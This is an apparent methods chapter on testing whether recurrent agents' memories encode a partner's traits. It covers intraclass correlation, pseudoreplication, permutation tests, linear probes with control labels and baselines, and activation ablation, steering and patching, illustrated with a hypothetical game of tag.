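$$\text{IICR} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i^2}\sum_{a,b}\big\|t_a^{(i)}-t_b^{(i)}\big\|}{\dfrac{1}{n(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{n_i n_j}\sum_{a,b}\big\|t_a^{(i)}-t_b^{(j)}\big\|}$$

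The IICR is the average distance between two embeddings of the same agent divided by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. Lower values mean agents are easier to tell apart. If distances vary little around their averages, the ICC is roughly $1 - \text{IICR}^2$.

The numerator includes the distance from each embedding to itself, which is always zero, so identical agents would score $(n_i-1)/n_i$ rather than 1. Their score would be 0.95 with 20 episodes per agent and 0.5 with two. A value below 1 is therefore not by itself evidence of a trait.

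Grover and colleagues tested encoders in two environments. In RoboSumo, 25 four-legged robots wrestle in pairs. In ParticleWorld, a "speaker" uses a short message to direct a "listener" to a landmark, and the encoder represents the listener. They trained one encoder to help imitate the agent, one to place episodes of the same agent close together, and one to do both. They computed the score for familiar agents in new pairings and for agents absent from training.

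| Training signal | RoboSumo, familiar agents | RoboSumo, new agents | ParticleWorld, familiar agents | ParticleWorld, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The imitation result in RoboSumo is the most informative. The encoder scored 0.23 on new robots, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.95, even though it wasn't trained to separate agents. But the test set had only five robots. The encoder also reads each robot's observations of its own body, so an unusual stance might be enough to identify a robot.

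The ParticleWorld scores for familiar listeners are harder to interpret because part of the separation between listeners may come from differences between their speakers, whose messages the listeners observe. Each listener had trained with two speakers, and the test appears to pair it with only the one held out from the encoder's training. If so, two episodes of the same listener share a speaker, while episodes of different listeners usually don't. For new listeners, the scores of 0.82 to 0.86 correspond to an ICC of only about 0.3.

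Grover and colleagues also gave new wrestlers their opponent's embedding as an extra input. These wrestlers beat unfamiliar opponents more often than wrestlers without the embedding did, and they did worse when given a random opponent's embedding instead. So the embeddings contained information about opponents that helped in later matches, but this doesn't show that an ordinary policy would store that information.

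### Why partners are the sample

The tag recordings contain 40,000 vectors, 200 episodes and ten partners. A claim about bold and cautious partners in general rests on the ten.

Suppose boldness has no effect on the coordinate, but each partner has habits of its own that give the partner effects a variance of 1. The average for the five bold partners will then differ from the average for the five cautious ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.70. What a difference of 0.70 seems to mean depends on what the experimenter counts as independent:

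| Treated as independent | Standard error | $t$ for a difference of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 timesteps | 0.045 | 16 |
| 200 episodes | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 10 partners | 0.70 | 1.0 |

Only the last row is right. Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* reports that at least 53% of papers in five leading neuroscience journals used data with several measurements per animal or cell, the design where this error arises.

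Adding partners would improve the comparison more than adding episodes. With unlimited episodes for the same ten partners, the standard error would fall only from 0.70 to 0.63. Doubling the number of partners instead would lower it to 0.49.

The number of partners also limits how precisely the experimenter can estimate the ICC. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to repeatedly draw whole individuals at random, with replacement, and recompute the ICC each time. When Xu and colleagues simulated this with ten individuals measured four times each, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 85% of the time. This is partly because when the same individual is drawn twice, the calculation treats the two copies as different individuals. Leaving out those pairs raised the figure to about 90%.

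In a permutation test, the experimenter computes the difference between bold and cautious partners, then reassigns the type labels among the partners in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. All of a partner's vectors must receive the same label in each reassignment. If only the size of the difference matters, swapping "bold" and "cautious" throughout doesn't change the result, so the number of distinct reassignments is the number of ways to divide the partners into two equal groups.

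| Partners of each type | Possible divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

With two partners of each type, no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many millions of timesteps the experimenter records. (Predicting the direction in advance halves these p-values, which still leaves 0.17 for two partners of each type.)

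Programs usually draw random relabellings instead of listing them all, which can hide the problem. With 199 random shuffles, a program can report a p-value as low as 1/200, even though shuffling four partners only repeats the same three divisions. Shuffling individual timesteps is invalid here, as it was for PCA. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) does this deliberately in one experiment to measure how badly such a test fails.

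*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) stresses that every permutation procedure makes an assumption about what the data would look like without the effect. Even the correct shuffle, which permutes partner labels, assumes that if boldness made no difference, any five of the ten partners might equally well have been the "bold" ones. If the experimenter trained the bold partners for twice as long as the others, a small p-value could reflect their training time.

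### Training runs as a further level

All of this concerns one trained tag agent. A claim about agents trained this way needs several, because the same algorithm can produce different networks from different random seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this to animal research, where researchers don't judge a species of rat by one rat's run through a maze.

If a score varies between training runs with variance $\sigma_R^2$ and between episodes of the same run with variance $\sigma_E^2$, its average over $R$ runs of $E$ episodes each has the variance

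$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RE}$$

More episodes reduce only the second term. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) estimated both terms for the rewards of simulated robots, using ten runs of ten episodes each, and concluded that recording 100 episodes per run would help only slightly.

Because each network has its own coordinates, the experimenter should compute the ICC within each network and then compare the results. Five training runs might give 0.20, 0.18, 0.17, 0.02 and 0.01. The average, 0.12, would obscure the gap between the first three runs and the last two, which suggests that this kind of training produces a partner effect only some of the time.

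Training seeds matter for the partners too. If the five bold partners are checkpoints from a single training run, they are closer to one partner than to five. Training each partner separately avoids this and may also make the partners more varied, since separate runs of one method can settle on different ways of moving (*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Papers also use "seed" for the random number that starts an episode. The 20 seeds per partner in the soup-cooking study by Mon-Williams and colleagues are repeated episodes, so they don't add trained networks to the sample.

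### Retesting in new episodes and on new maps

The most direct test of stability is to measure the same partners again. In tag, the experimenter can average each partner's first ten episodes and last ten episodes separately, then correlate the two averages across partners. With the variances above, the expected correlation is 0.69. Even a perfectly stable trait would give a correlation below 1, because averaging over ten episodes leaves some noise.

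If the partner effect is general, a retest on a different map should then give about the same correlation. If it gives 0.35, about half of what looked like a partner effect is specific to the first map. Ten partners are too few to establish this, because the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.69 would run from about 0.11 to 0.92. Hertel and colleagues report that most of the animal-tracking studies they cite followed 25 to 50 individuals, which would also be a reasonable target for simulated partners.

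### Switching the partner during an episode

Retests can show that a coordinate returns to the same value with the same partner, but not how it gets there. To see how, the experimenter can replace the partner mid-episode without resetting the agent's memory, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did in their kitchen environment.

The possible explanations for a coordinate predict different responses to a switch from a cautious partner to a bold one:

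- If the coordinate tracks the current distance, it changes as soon as the distance does, and changes back whenever the bold partner happens to move away.
- If it holds a record of how the partner has been behaving, it moves gradually towards its usual value for bold partners and stays there through moments when the partner is far away.
- If it reflects the map, the starting position or the agent's own trait, it stays where it was.

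The new partner should take over the old one's body, with the same position and appearance. The switch then can't affect the agent's observations or its memory vector until the new partner does something the old one would not have done. An immediate jump in the memory vector would mean that something else, such as a change of colour, had revealed the switch.

The speed of the change gives a clue to how the memory works. If the memory decays at a constant rate, the coordinate's distance from its new value shrinks by the same fraction at each step. At 10% per step, the coordinate is halfway there after about seven steps, whenever the switch happens. A coordinate that averages the partner's behaviour over the episode so far changes more slowly the later the switch comes. It reaches the halfway point at step 100 if the switch is at step 50, and at step 160 if the switch is at step 80. Varying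 the time of the switch therefore distinguishes the two kinds of memory.

Some episodes should switch from a cautious partner to a bold one and others from a bold partner to a cautious one, because a coordinate that drifts upward with time would appear to respond correctly to one of these switches. Other episodes should swap one bold partner for another, to show how much the coordinate moves when the individual changes but the type doesn't. The switches should involve many different pairs of partners, since a hundred switches between the same two are evidence about that pair only.

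A coordinate that doesn't move after the partner is switched is harder to interpret. An agent whose partner never changed during training had no need to keep updating its estimate of the partner's type, so it may form one in the first fifty steps and keep it until the game ends. Its memory could still encode the partner's type well in games without a switch. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided this difficulty by switching the partner at a random point mid-game in about half of the training episodes. That makes a clear response to a switch more likely, but an agent trained without switches might not show it.

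## Training a probe and choosing its baselines

An experimenter who tracks only one coordinate of the memory vector can miss a trait that is spread over many units. A probe combines all 128 units to predict the trait, which makes it more sensitive than any single coordinate but also more likely to pick up spurious correlations.

### How a linear probe works

When a trait has two types, the usual linear probe is logistic regression, as in the Capture the Flag study. It computes

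$$P(\text{bold} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per unit and $b$ is a single number. If $z_i$ is the true type of the partner in recording $i$, training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(z_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The first part is the cross-entropy loss. A vector adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives the true type a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The second part, called L2 regularisation or weight decay, penalises large weights, which a probe often needs if it relies on small accidental differences. But the penalty can also keep the probe from detecting a real trait that accounts for little of the variance. If the difference between types is half as large, the probe needs weights twice as large to give the same output, and the penalty is four times as high. The experimenter should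 therefore try several values of $\lambda$ on recordings not used in the final test.

Accuracy on held-out recordings shows that the rule works beyond the vectors used to fit it, but how far beyond depends on what was held out. Held-out steps from the same episodes may be nearly identical to the training steps. New episodes with the same partners test the rule only for those partners. Testing whether it works for bold and cautious partners in general requires new partners.

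### Ten points in 128 dimensions

Suppose the experimenter averages all of each partner's memory vectors, which gives ten points $m_1, \dots, m_{10}$, and labels each point $y_p = +1$ or $-1$. A linear rule that gets every label right only has to satisfy

$$w \cdot m_p + b = y_p \quad \text{for } p = 1, \dots, 10$$

These are ten equations with 129 unknowns. Unless the ten points lie in a flat space of fewer than nine dimensions, the equations have a solution for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible labellings. In a plane, a straight line can produce only 92 of these labellings (if no three points are in line). Perfect separation of the ten averages in 128 dimensions is therefore no evidence about boldness. The penalty doesn't necessarily help, because halving $w$ and $b$ leaves every classification unchanged.

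### How a probe can recall a partner's label

New episodes don't solve the problem if they come from the same partners. Suppose the agent's memory contains nothing about boldness, but each partner has some habit that shifts the episode's average vector by 1 along a direction $u_p$ of its own. The ten directions are perpendicular, and everything else that varies between episodes has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. A probe could learn the weights

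$$w = \sum_{p\ \text{bold}} u_p - \sum_{p\ \text{cautious}} u_p$$

The output $w \cdot h$ is then +1 for bold partners and −1 for cautious ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{10} = 0.63$. Its sign is right in 94% of new episodes. But the probe only maps each partner's identity to its assigned label. If the experimenter labels any other set of five partners "bold" and refits the weights, the accuracy is still 94%.

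*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) measured this leak in classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings made on people's phones. The smallest group had 11 people with the disease and 11 without, each with at least 100 recordings. The researchers split the recordings at random, so every person could appear in both training and test data. They then reassigned the diagnoses at random, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. Classifiers trained on these random diagnoses had an AUC of about 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5, and the classifier trained on the true diagnoses did no better.

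The same check can also detect a real signal. When people tapped on the screen instead of speaking, the true diagnoses scored clearly higher than most random ones. Scores for random diagnoses also fell as the number of people rose, because one person is harder to recognise among 240 than among 22.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, found the leak in brain recordings from 33 people with depression and 30 without. The AUC was 0.9996 when they split two-second segments at random and 0.939 when they held out whole people. They also trained a classifier only to identify the person, and looking up that person's diagnosis gave perfect results. The random split also looked more reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 across repeats, against 0.045 for the correct split.

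Randomising the label of each vector separately would not reveal the leak. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, probes trained on labels randomised this way scored between 0.478 and 0.486, about chance. This control suits the paper's question of whether any two sets of activations are trivially separable. But in tag, all vectors from the same partner have to share a label, because otherwise there is no link between partner and label for the probe to learn.

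### Holding out whole partners

If the test partners are absent from training, recognising the training partners no longer helps. In the example with ten habits, a new partner shifts the memory in a direction that doesn't affect the probe's output, and accuracy drops from 94% to 50%.

Leaving out one partner at a time can make the probe's accuracy misleadingly low. With five bold and five cautious partners, leaving out a bold one leaves four bold and five cautious partners in the training data. If the vectors contain nothing useful, the probe does best by always answering "cautious", which is wrong for the partner left out. The same happens in reverse for cautious partners, so the accuracy is 0% instead of the 50% expected by chance. Leaving out one bold and one cautious partner together keeps the training data balanced, and there are 25 such pairs. Because the 25 results rely on heavily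 overlapping data, the experimenter should judge their average by repeating the whole procedure for all 126 ways to divide the partners into two groups of five and comparing the averages.

An experimenter has to make every choice that uses the data, including the scaling of units, any PCA, the layer, the timestep and $\lambda$, without using the test partners. Someone who tries 20 timesteps and reports the best test score has used the test partners to choose the timestep.

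Transient states need a similar precaution with time. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes to predict slowly changing quantities from language models' activations. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median share of variance explained was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on a different sequence, so leakage between the training and test data usually made little difference. But for one process, one model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.64 on later parts of the same sequence and to 0.74 on different sequences. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of a problem on the same side of the split, which changed the scores of its error-detecting probes by at most 0.003. A random split can therefore be harmless, but confirming this requires running the stricter split too.

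Some researchers object to holding out whole individuals. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that a split by identity can break the assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution. The objection has some force with only ten partners. If four bold partners chase aggressively and the fifth is bold in some other way, a probe trained on the four may fail on the fifth even though the agent's memory encodes the boldness of all five. Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend adding individuals instead of returning to the random split, and adding them is easy in a simulator. For one of its tests, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) set in advance a minimum of 25 separate groups for a five-way split, well above the ten partners here.

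### Control labels and selectivity

Giving each individual a random label has a counterpart in language research. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

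| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise far more. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help.

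In tag, the random labels are assigned to partners instead of words. With the ten habits and a split by episode, the probe scores 94% on both real and random labels, so selectivity is zero. When whole partners are held out, the probe cannot learn their random labels, so the control score is about 50% on average. The random labels then mainly show how far scores vary from 50% by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two kinds of random control differed more in their spread than in their averages, which is a good reason to report the spread.

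*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. This matters less in tag, where memorised partners are the concern. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a high control score. This applies directly to the ten habits, because the agent's memory does contain each partner's identity. The 94% shows that the partners are recognisable, and the only mistake is to interpret this as boldness.

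*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the rule is to learn as well as its final accuracy. The measure would not separate boldness from the ten habits, since real and random labels would need the same number of bits.

Recent papers still use control tasks, which can change a conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes seemed to read an object's colour from six language models. For one model, the probe's top ten guesses included the right answer 82% of the time, but the control probe's did so 88% of the time. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses could score well without using the activations. The paper rejected all six results.

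High selectivity is weaker evidence than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, suggests when it writes that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In the earlier example, the agent's memory holds only whether the partner is near, yet a probe for boldness is right 80% of the time. Over the other 125 divisions of the partners, the best possible accuracy averages 58%, so the selectivity is 22 points. The probe also scores 80% on new partners. Neither control reveals that the probe relies on nearness rather than boldness, because nearness does differ between the two types.

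A control that tests whether a probe is only reading circumstances must preserve the relationship between those circumstances and the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. In the two models tested, the real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 in AUC. In tag, the experimenter can hold out whole partners and shuffle the training labels only among vectors with the same distance, role and time. For the agent that remembers only nearness, the control then scores 80%, the same as the real probe,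 and the selectivity drops to zero.

For a label that changes during an episode, such as who is chasing, a suitable method is to swap whole label sequences between recordings (*Refit the Probe*, 2026). This keeps each label's typical timing but breaks its connection with the activations.

### Baselines and what each one rules out

Control labels change what the probe has to predict. A baseline keeps the true labels and changes what the probe receives.

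| Input to the probe | What it means if the score matches the memory vector's |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | The score comes from label frequencies or from fitting noise |
| Memory of an untrained network | Training need not have made the trait any easier to read |
| Current observation | The trait may be readable without any memory |
| History of observations and actions | The network may have kept most of the available information, without making it easier to read |
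| Position, distance, role, time and game score | The probe may be reading circumstances |

**Random vectors**, which Mon-Williams and colleagues used, are the weakest baseline. Beating it shows that the activations contain something related to the partner, but that could be just the number of soups delivered so far. The baseline does show how well a probe can score from unequal label frequencies alone. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks and predicted where each would end up. After standard training, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could do well by always predicting that landmark. They solved this by shuffling the agents' order in every training episode.

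**An untrained network** with the same design should process the same recorded observations. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran this test on a policy that builds molecules step by step. Linear probes read every tested property about as well from an untrained copy as from the trained policy, with scores differing by at most 0.036. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. These probes could not detect what training had changed, even though the trained policy builds much better molecules.

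*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found in a simulation that a linear probe can read a property as easily from a wide enough random network as from a trained one. The activations were still arranged differently, lying on a flat plane in the trained network and forming a saddle in the random one. Equal probe scores are therefore not evidence that the trained network learned the trait, but the two networks may still represent it differently.

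Probing **the current observation** tests whether memory is needed at all. Bush and colleagues used this baseline when predicting their Sokoban agent's actions up to ten steps ahead. Probes on the network's memory beat probes on the observation, but not by much. If they had reported only the score for memory, the memory would have looked much more informative.

**The full history** sets an upper limit. If $x_{1:t}$ contains every observation and action that the network has received, then

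$$I(z; h_t) \le I(z; x_{1:t})$$

because the network computes $h_t$ from $x_{1:t}$. The experimenter can estimate the limit by training a separate recurrent classifier to predict the partner's type from the history. If this classifier scores 90% on new partners and the memory probe 60%, the agent has probably discarded or obscured much of the information. If both score 55%, the agent may never have had enough information to tell the partners apart. A linear probe on the raw history is less useful as a limit, because 200 observations side by side give it far too many weights to fit.

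**Position and score** belong in the same baseline as the other circumstances. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the text. For tag, the baseline should therefore be able to combine distance, role and score nonlinearly. The experimenter then adds the memory vector to the same inputs and measures the improvement on new partners. An improvement would show that the memory contains something about the partner beyond the circumstances in the baseline.

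### Recognising a policy by where it goes

Kang and Narasimhan designed their tests around a confusion between three things that can identify a policy:

- $p(s)$, how often it visits each state;
- $p(a)$, how often it takes each action;
- $\pi(a \mid s)$, which action it takes in a given state.

Only the last is the policy itself. In the public robot recordings described earlier, $p(s)$ alone was often enough to identify it.

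To prevent this, Kang and Narasimhan divide each policy's recordings into an ordinary region and a shifted region with different states or actions. They call training on the ordinary region and testing on the shifted one "specialization", and the reverse "generalization". Other versions shift only one policy or add a policy that was absent from training.

They compared their method with three encoders on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. The larger datasets have more and longer episodes. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe that identifies the policy, averaged over two training runs.

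| Method | Original data, specialization | 10× data, specialization | 20× data, specialization | 20× data, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Transformer encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Diffusion model | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Kang and Narasimhan's method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The method's perfect score on the largest dataset holds in only one direction; when trained on the shifted region instead, the method scored 0.74, only 0.02 above the autoencoder. The larger datasets also combine longer episodes with harder splits, so the table doesn't show how much of the other methods' decline comes from the shift.

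The results are less favourable to the new method in a test with artificial policies, each a randomly generated function from states to actions. Its probe accuracy tied at 0.611 with that of a VQ-VAE, an encoder that describes each episode with a few entries from a learned list, although the paper's text reports the new method's accuracy as the highest. The VQ-VAE also varied less between runs (0.047 against 0.110) and did better when a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the policy (0.589 against 0.478). The paper calls this a test of specialization in the text, but of generalization in the table's caption and a later summary.

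Formula 1 data show the effect of a shift more directly. With 21 drivers, random guessing is right 4.8% of the time. The new method identified the driver correctly in 27% of cases without a shift, 19% when trained on other circuits and tested on Monaco, and only 5% when trained on Monaco and tested on other circuits. The 5% result may be partly because one circuit supplies less training data. The track was also easier to identify from the embeddings than the driver was.

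These vectors are learned embeddings, not a playing agent's activations. In most of these tests, the same policies appear in training and testing, so a high score means the probe can recognise individual policies. But the shifted splits are useful for activations too. For example, the experimenter can train a probe for boldness on steps where the players are far apart, then test it on steps where the agent is close to new partners. If the agent's memory encodes only how close the players are, the training vectors will all be similar and the probe can't learn to detect boldness from them.

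### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can fail to read a trait even when its input contains the necessary information. Matiisen and colleagues used linear probes to read the other agents' final landmarks from the first hidden layer with 50% to 70% accuracy, where guessing scores 33%. The same kind of probe did worse on the agent's observations. These agents had no memory, so the network computed the hidden layer from the current observation alone, which must have contained at least as much information about the landmarks. The first layer only made that information easier for a linear probe to extract.

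Logistic regression can also miss a trait that the activations fully determine. Suppose one unit of the tag agent's memory is +1 when the agent is chasing and −1 when the partner is. A second unit is +1 for bold partners and −1 for cautious ones while the agent is chasing, and the reverse while the partner is chasing. The product of the two units is then always +1 for bold partners and −1 for cautious ones. But if all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression gives both units a weight of zero and does no better than chance. Fitting a separate probe for each role fixes this, because within one role the second unit is enough to identify the partner's type.

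Kang and Narasimhan's results include a similar gap. In the generalization test on the largest Hopper dataset, the linear probe scored 0.74 on their embeddings, but a nearest-neighbour rule identified the policy every time.

If a linear probe fails, a small nonlinear one is worth trying with the same held-out partners and control labels. For one group of models in *Refit the Probe*, a probe with one hidden layer recovered no more than the linear probe and usually did slightly worse. This makes a nonlinear encoding less likely in those models, though a different probe might still find one.

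The probe can also fail because the experimenter recorded the wrong layer, stopped before the partner had revealed its type, set $\lambda$ too high or used too few partners. One way to check is to add the same small vector to every recording from five randomly chosen partners, then test whether the probe can pick out those five when their recordings are held out. Repeating this with increasingly long vectors shows how large a linear difference between types must be for the probe to detect it with ten partners.

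## Changing the activations to test whether the policy uses them

A probe might read boldness from the tag agent's memory in games with new partners, and beat every baseline, even if the agent doesn't use that information when choosing its actions. To find out whether it does, the experimenter has to change the memory vector during a game and see whether the agent's actions change.

Comparing separately trained agents can't replace changing the activations. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained some soup-cooking agents that saw the kitchen only from their own position. Those trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for networks without memory. Memory clearly helps, but a cook has to remember other things besides its partner, so these scores don't show that the agents use what they remember about the partner.

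### Why readable information may have no effect

The later parts of the network may not use the trait information. Suppose the tag agent computes scores for five actions as $Wh$, where $W$ has 5 rows and 128 columns. Then $h$ can move in at least 123 mutually perpendicular directions without changing any score, and the trait could lie along one of them. An edit along that direction wouldn't change the current action, but it can change the action ten steps later, because the next memory vector depends on the current one.

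The current observation can also influence a policy's actions more than the information a probe recovers. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robots that follow written instructions. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, the four policies they tested went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet in the two policies they probed, a linear probe recovered the requested object almost perfectly.

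The policies still used language to some extent. On one set of tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut a policy's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. The failures probably occur because robot training data often pair a scene with a single task, so a policy can infer the target without relying much on the instruction. Jiang and colleagues do not claim a causal mechanism. Their probe result is also less surprising than it sounds, because they probed the activations at the instruction's own words, and those activations naturally reflect the words themselves.

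### Three ways to edit a memory vector

Each edit can use a direction $v$ of length 1 that represents the trait. In the 128-unit example, the coordinate $v \cdot h$ is close to +1 for bold partners and −1 for cautious ones.

To remove the direction, the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\,v$$

where $m$ is the average coordinate over all recordings. The network can restore the information from new observations, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step, before the network computes its next action and memory vector. If the policy uses the trait, it should now treat bold and cautious partners more alike.

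With two distinct types, this edit sets the coordinate to a value the network never produces, because the average of +1 and −1 is 0, which is seven standard deviations from either group. Copying the coordinate, step by step, from a randomly chosen episode is safer. The network does produce these values, but they carry no information about the current partner. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a paper on how interventions mislead, describes an existing method called causal scrubbing that resamples activations for the same reason.

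To steer the policy, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha = 2$ turns a typical "cautious" value into a "bold" one. Trying 0.5, 1 and 2 shows whether the agent's play changes steadily as $\alpha$ increases. A value of 20 would show only how the policy reacts to a memory state that never occurs in play.

A probe's weights can be a poor choice for $v$. Suppose one unit holds $z + n$, where $z$ is the partner's type and $n$ is an unrelated fluctuation, and a second unit holds only $n$. The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first to recover $z$, so its weights point along (1, −1). But a bold partner raises only the first unit, along (1, 0). If the policy's score for "step back" is the sum of the two units, a bold partner raises that score, while adding a multiple of (1, −1) leaves it unchanged. The experimenter would wrongly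 conclude that the policy ignores the trait. Subtracting the average vector for cautious partners from the average for bold ones, in matched circumstances, gives the right direction, (1, 0).

The third edit is a transplant, which copies activations from a donor episode into the current one. Researchers usually call this activation patching. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the copied part can be a whole layer, a single unit or any set of directions. For one direction, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula

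$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Transplanting the whole activation vector also copies the donor's memory of positions, roles and everything else. The donor and recipient must use the same network, and in an LSTM both the hidden state and the cell state must be replaced.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports transplanting whole memory vectors between reinforcement learning agents. In ordinary episodes, agents most often took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. When they started with a memory vector from an agent that had already settled, they took about 50. Randomising the dimensions that ranked highest in a correlation analysis brought this back to about 250. Since the agents did no worse than usual after this edit, it probably erased useful information without disrupting the rest of the network. However, that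 information was about the solution to a task, not another agent's trait.

### A transplant in the game of tag

The policy computes its action probabilities from $h_t$, so replacing all of $h_t$ reproduces the donor's probabilities, whatever information the vector contains. The experimenter should instead replace $h_{t-1}$ and let the network process the current observation before it acts.

1. Estimate $v$ from three bold and three cautious partners, and keep the other two of each type for the transplants.
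2. Stop a game with one of these four at step 100 and save the full state of the simulator.
3. Find memory vectors from the same step of other games in which the players had nearly the same positions and the same roles. Take one donor from a partner of the other type and one from a different partner of the same type.
4. For each donor, reload the saved game, replace the memory vector and record the action probabilities after the next observation.
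5. Play each copy to the end with the same random seeds and record the reward.
6. Repeat with both types of current partner, and again with only the donor's coordinate along $v$.

The results might look like this:

| Current partner | Donor's partner | Chance of stepping back | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.30 | 10 |
| Cautious | Bold | 0.60 | 8 |
| Bold | Cautious | 0.32 | 5 |
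| Bold | Bold | 0.62 | 7 |

A bold donor raises the chance of stepping back by 0.30, whoever the current partner is. The remaining 0.02 difference between current partners comes from imperfect matching.

The rewards are evidence that the transplant does more than disrupt the network. A memory of the wrong type lowers the agent's reward by 2 points with either partner, so a bold donor hurts the agent against a cautious partner and helps it against a bold one. Disruption alone would lower the reward in both cases.

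The same-type donor shows how much any foreign memory disturbs the agent. When the experimenter edits only the coordinate along $v$, two more comparisons are useful. One is an edit of the same length in a random direction, repeated for many directions. This comparison is easy to beat, because a random direction in 128 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to any particular one. If an action score depends on a single direction, a random edit typically moves it only 9% ($1/\sqrt{128}$) as much as an edit along that direction.

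The other comparison is an edit of equal length along the direction for an unrelated variable, such as time in the episode. Time has a standard deviation of 4 in the example, so an edit of length 2 stays well within its normal range. If this edit makes the agent retreat as much as the trait edit does, the retreat is not specific to boldness.

### Reading the result

To distinguish a trait from a passing situation, researchers can also use a donor vector from a game with the same type of partner, recorded when the players were a different distance apart.

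| What the memory holds | Other type, same distance | Same type, different distance | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's type, which the policy uses | Play shifts towards the donor's type | Little change | Until the current partner's behaviour outweighs it |
| Only the current distance, which the policy uses | Little change | Play shifts | One or two steps |
| The partner's type, which the policy ignores | No more change than with a same-type donor | Play shifts only if the policy uses the remembered distance | Nothing to fade in the first comparison |

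A transplant can also distinguish the two kinds of memory that a switch of partners can, because its effect fades at a different rate in each. Suppose the transplant adds 2 to the trait coordinate at step 100 and the observations stay the same. If the memory decays by 10% per step, 0.24 of the added 2 remains after 20 steps. If the coordinate averages the partner's behaviour over the episode so far, 1.67 remains after 20 steps and 1 remains at the end of the game.

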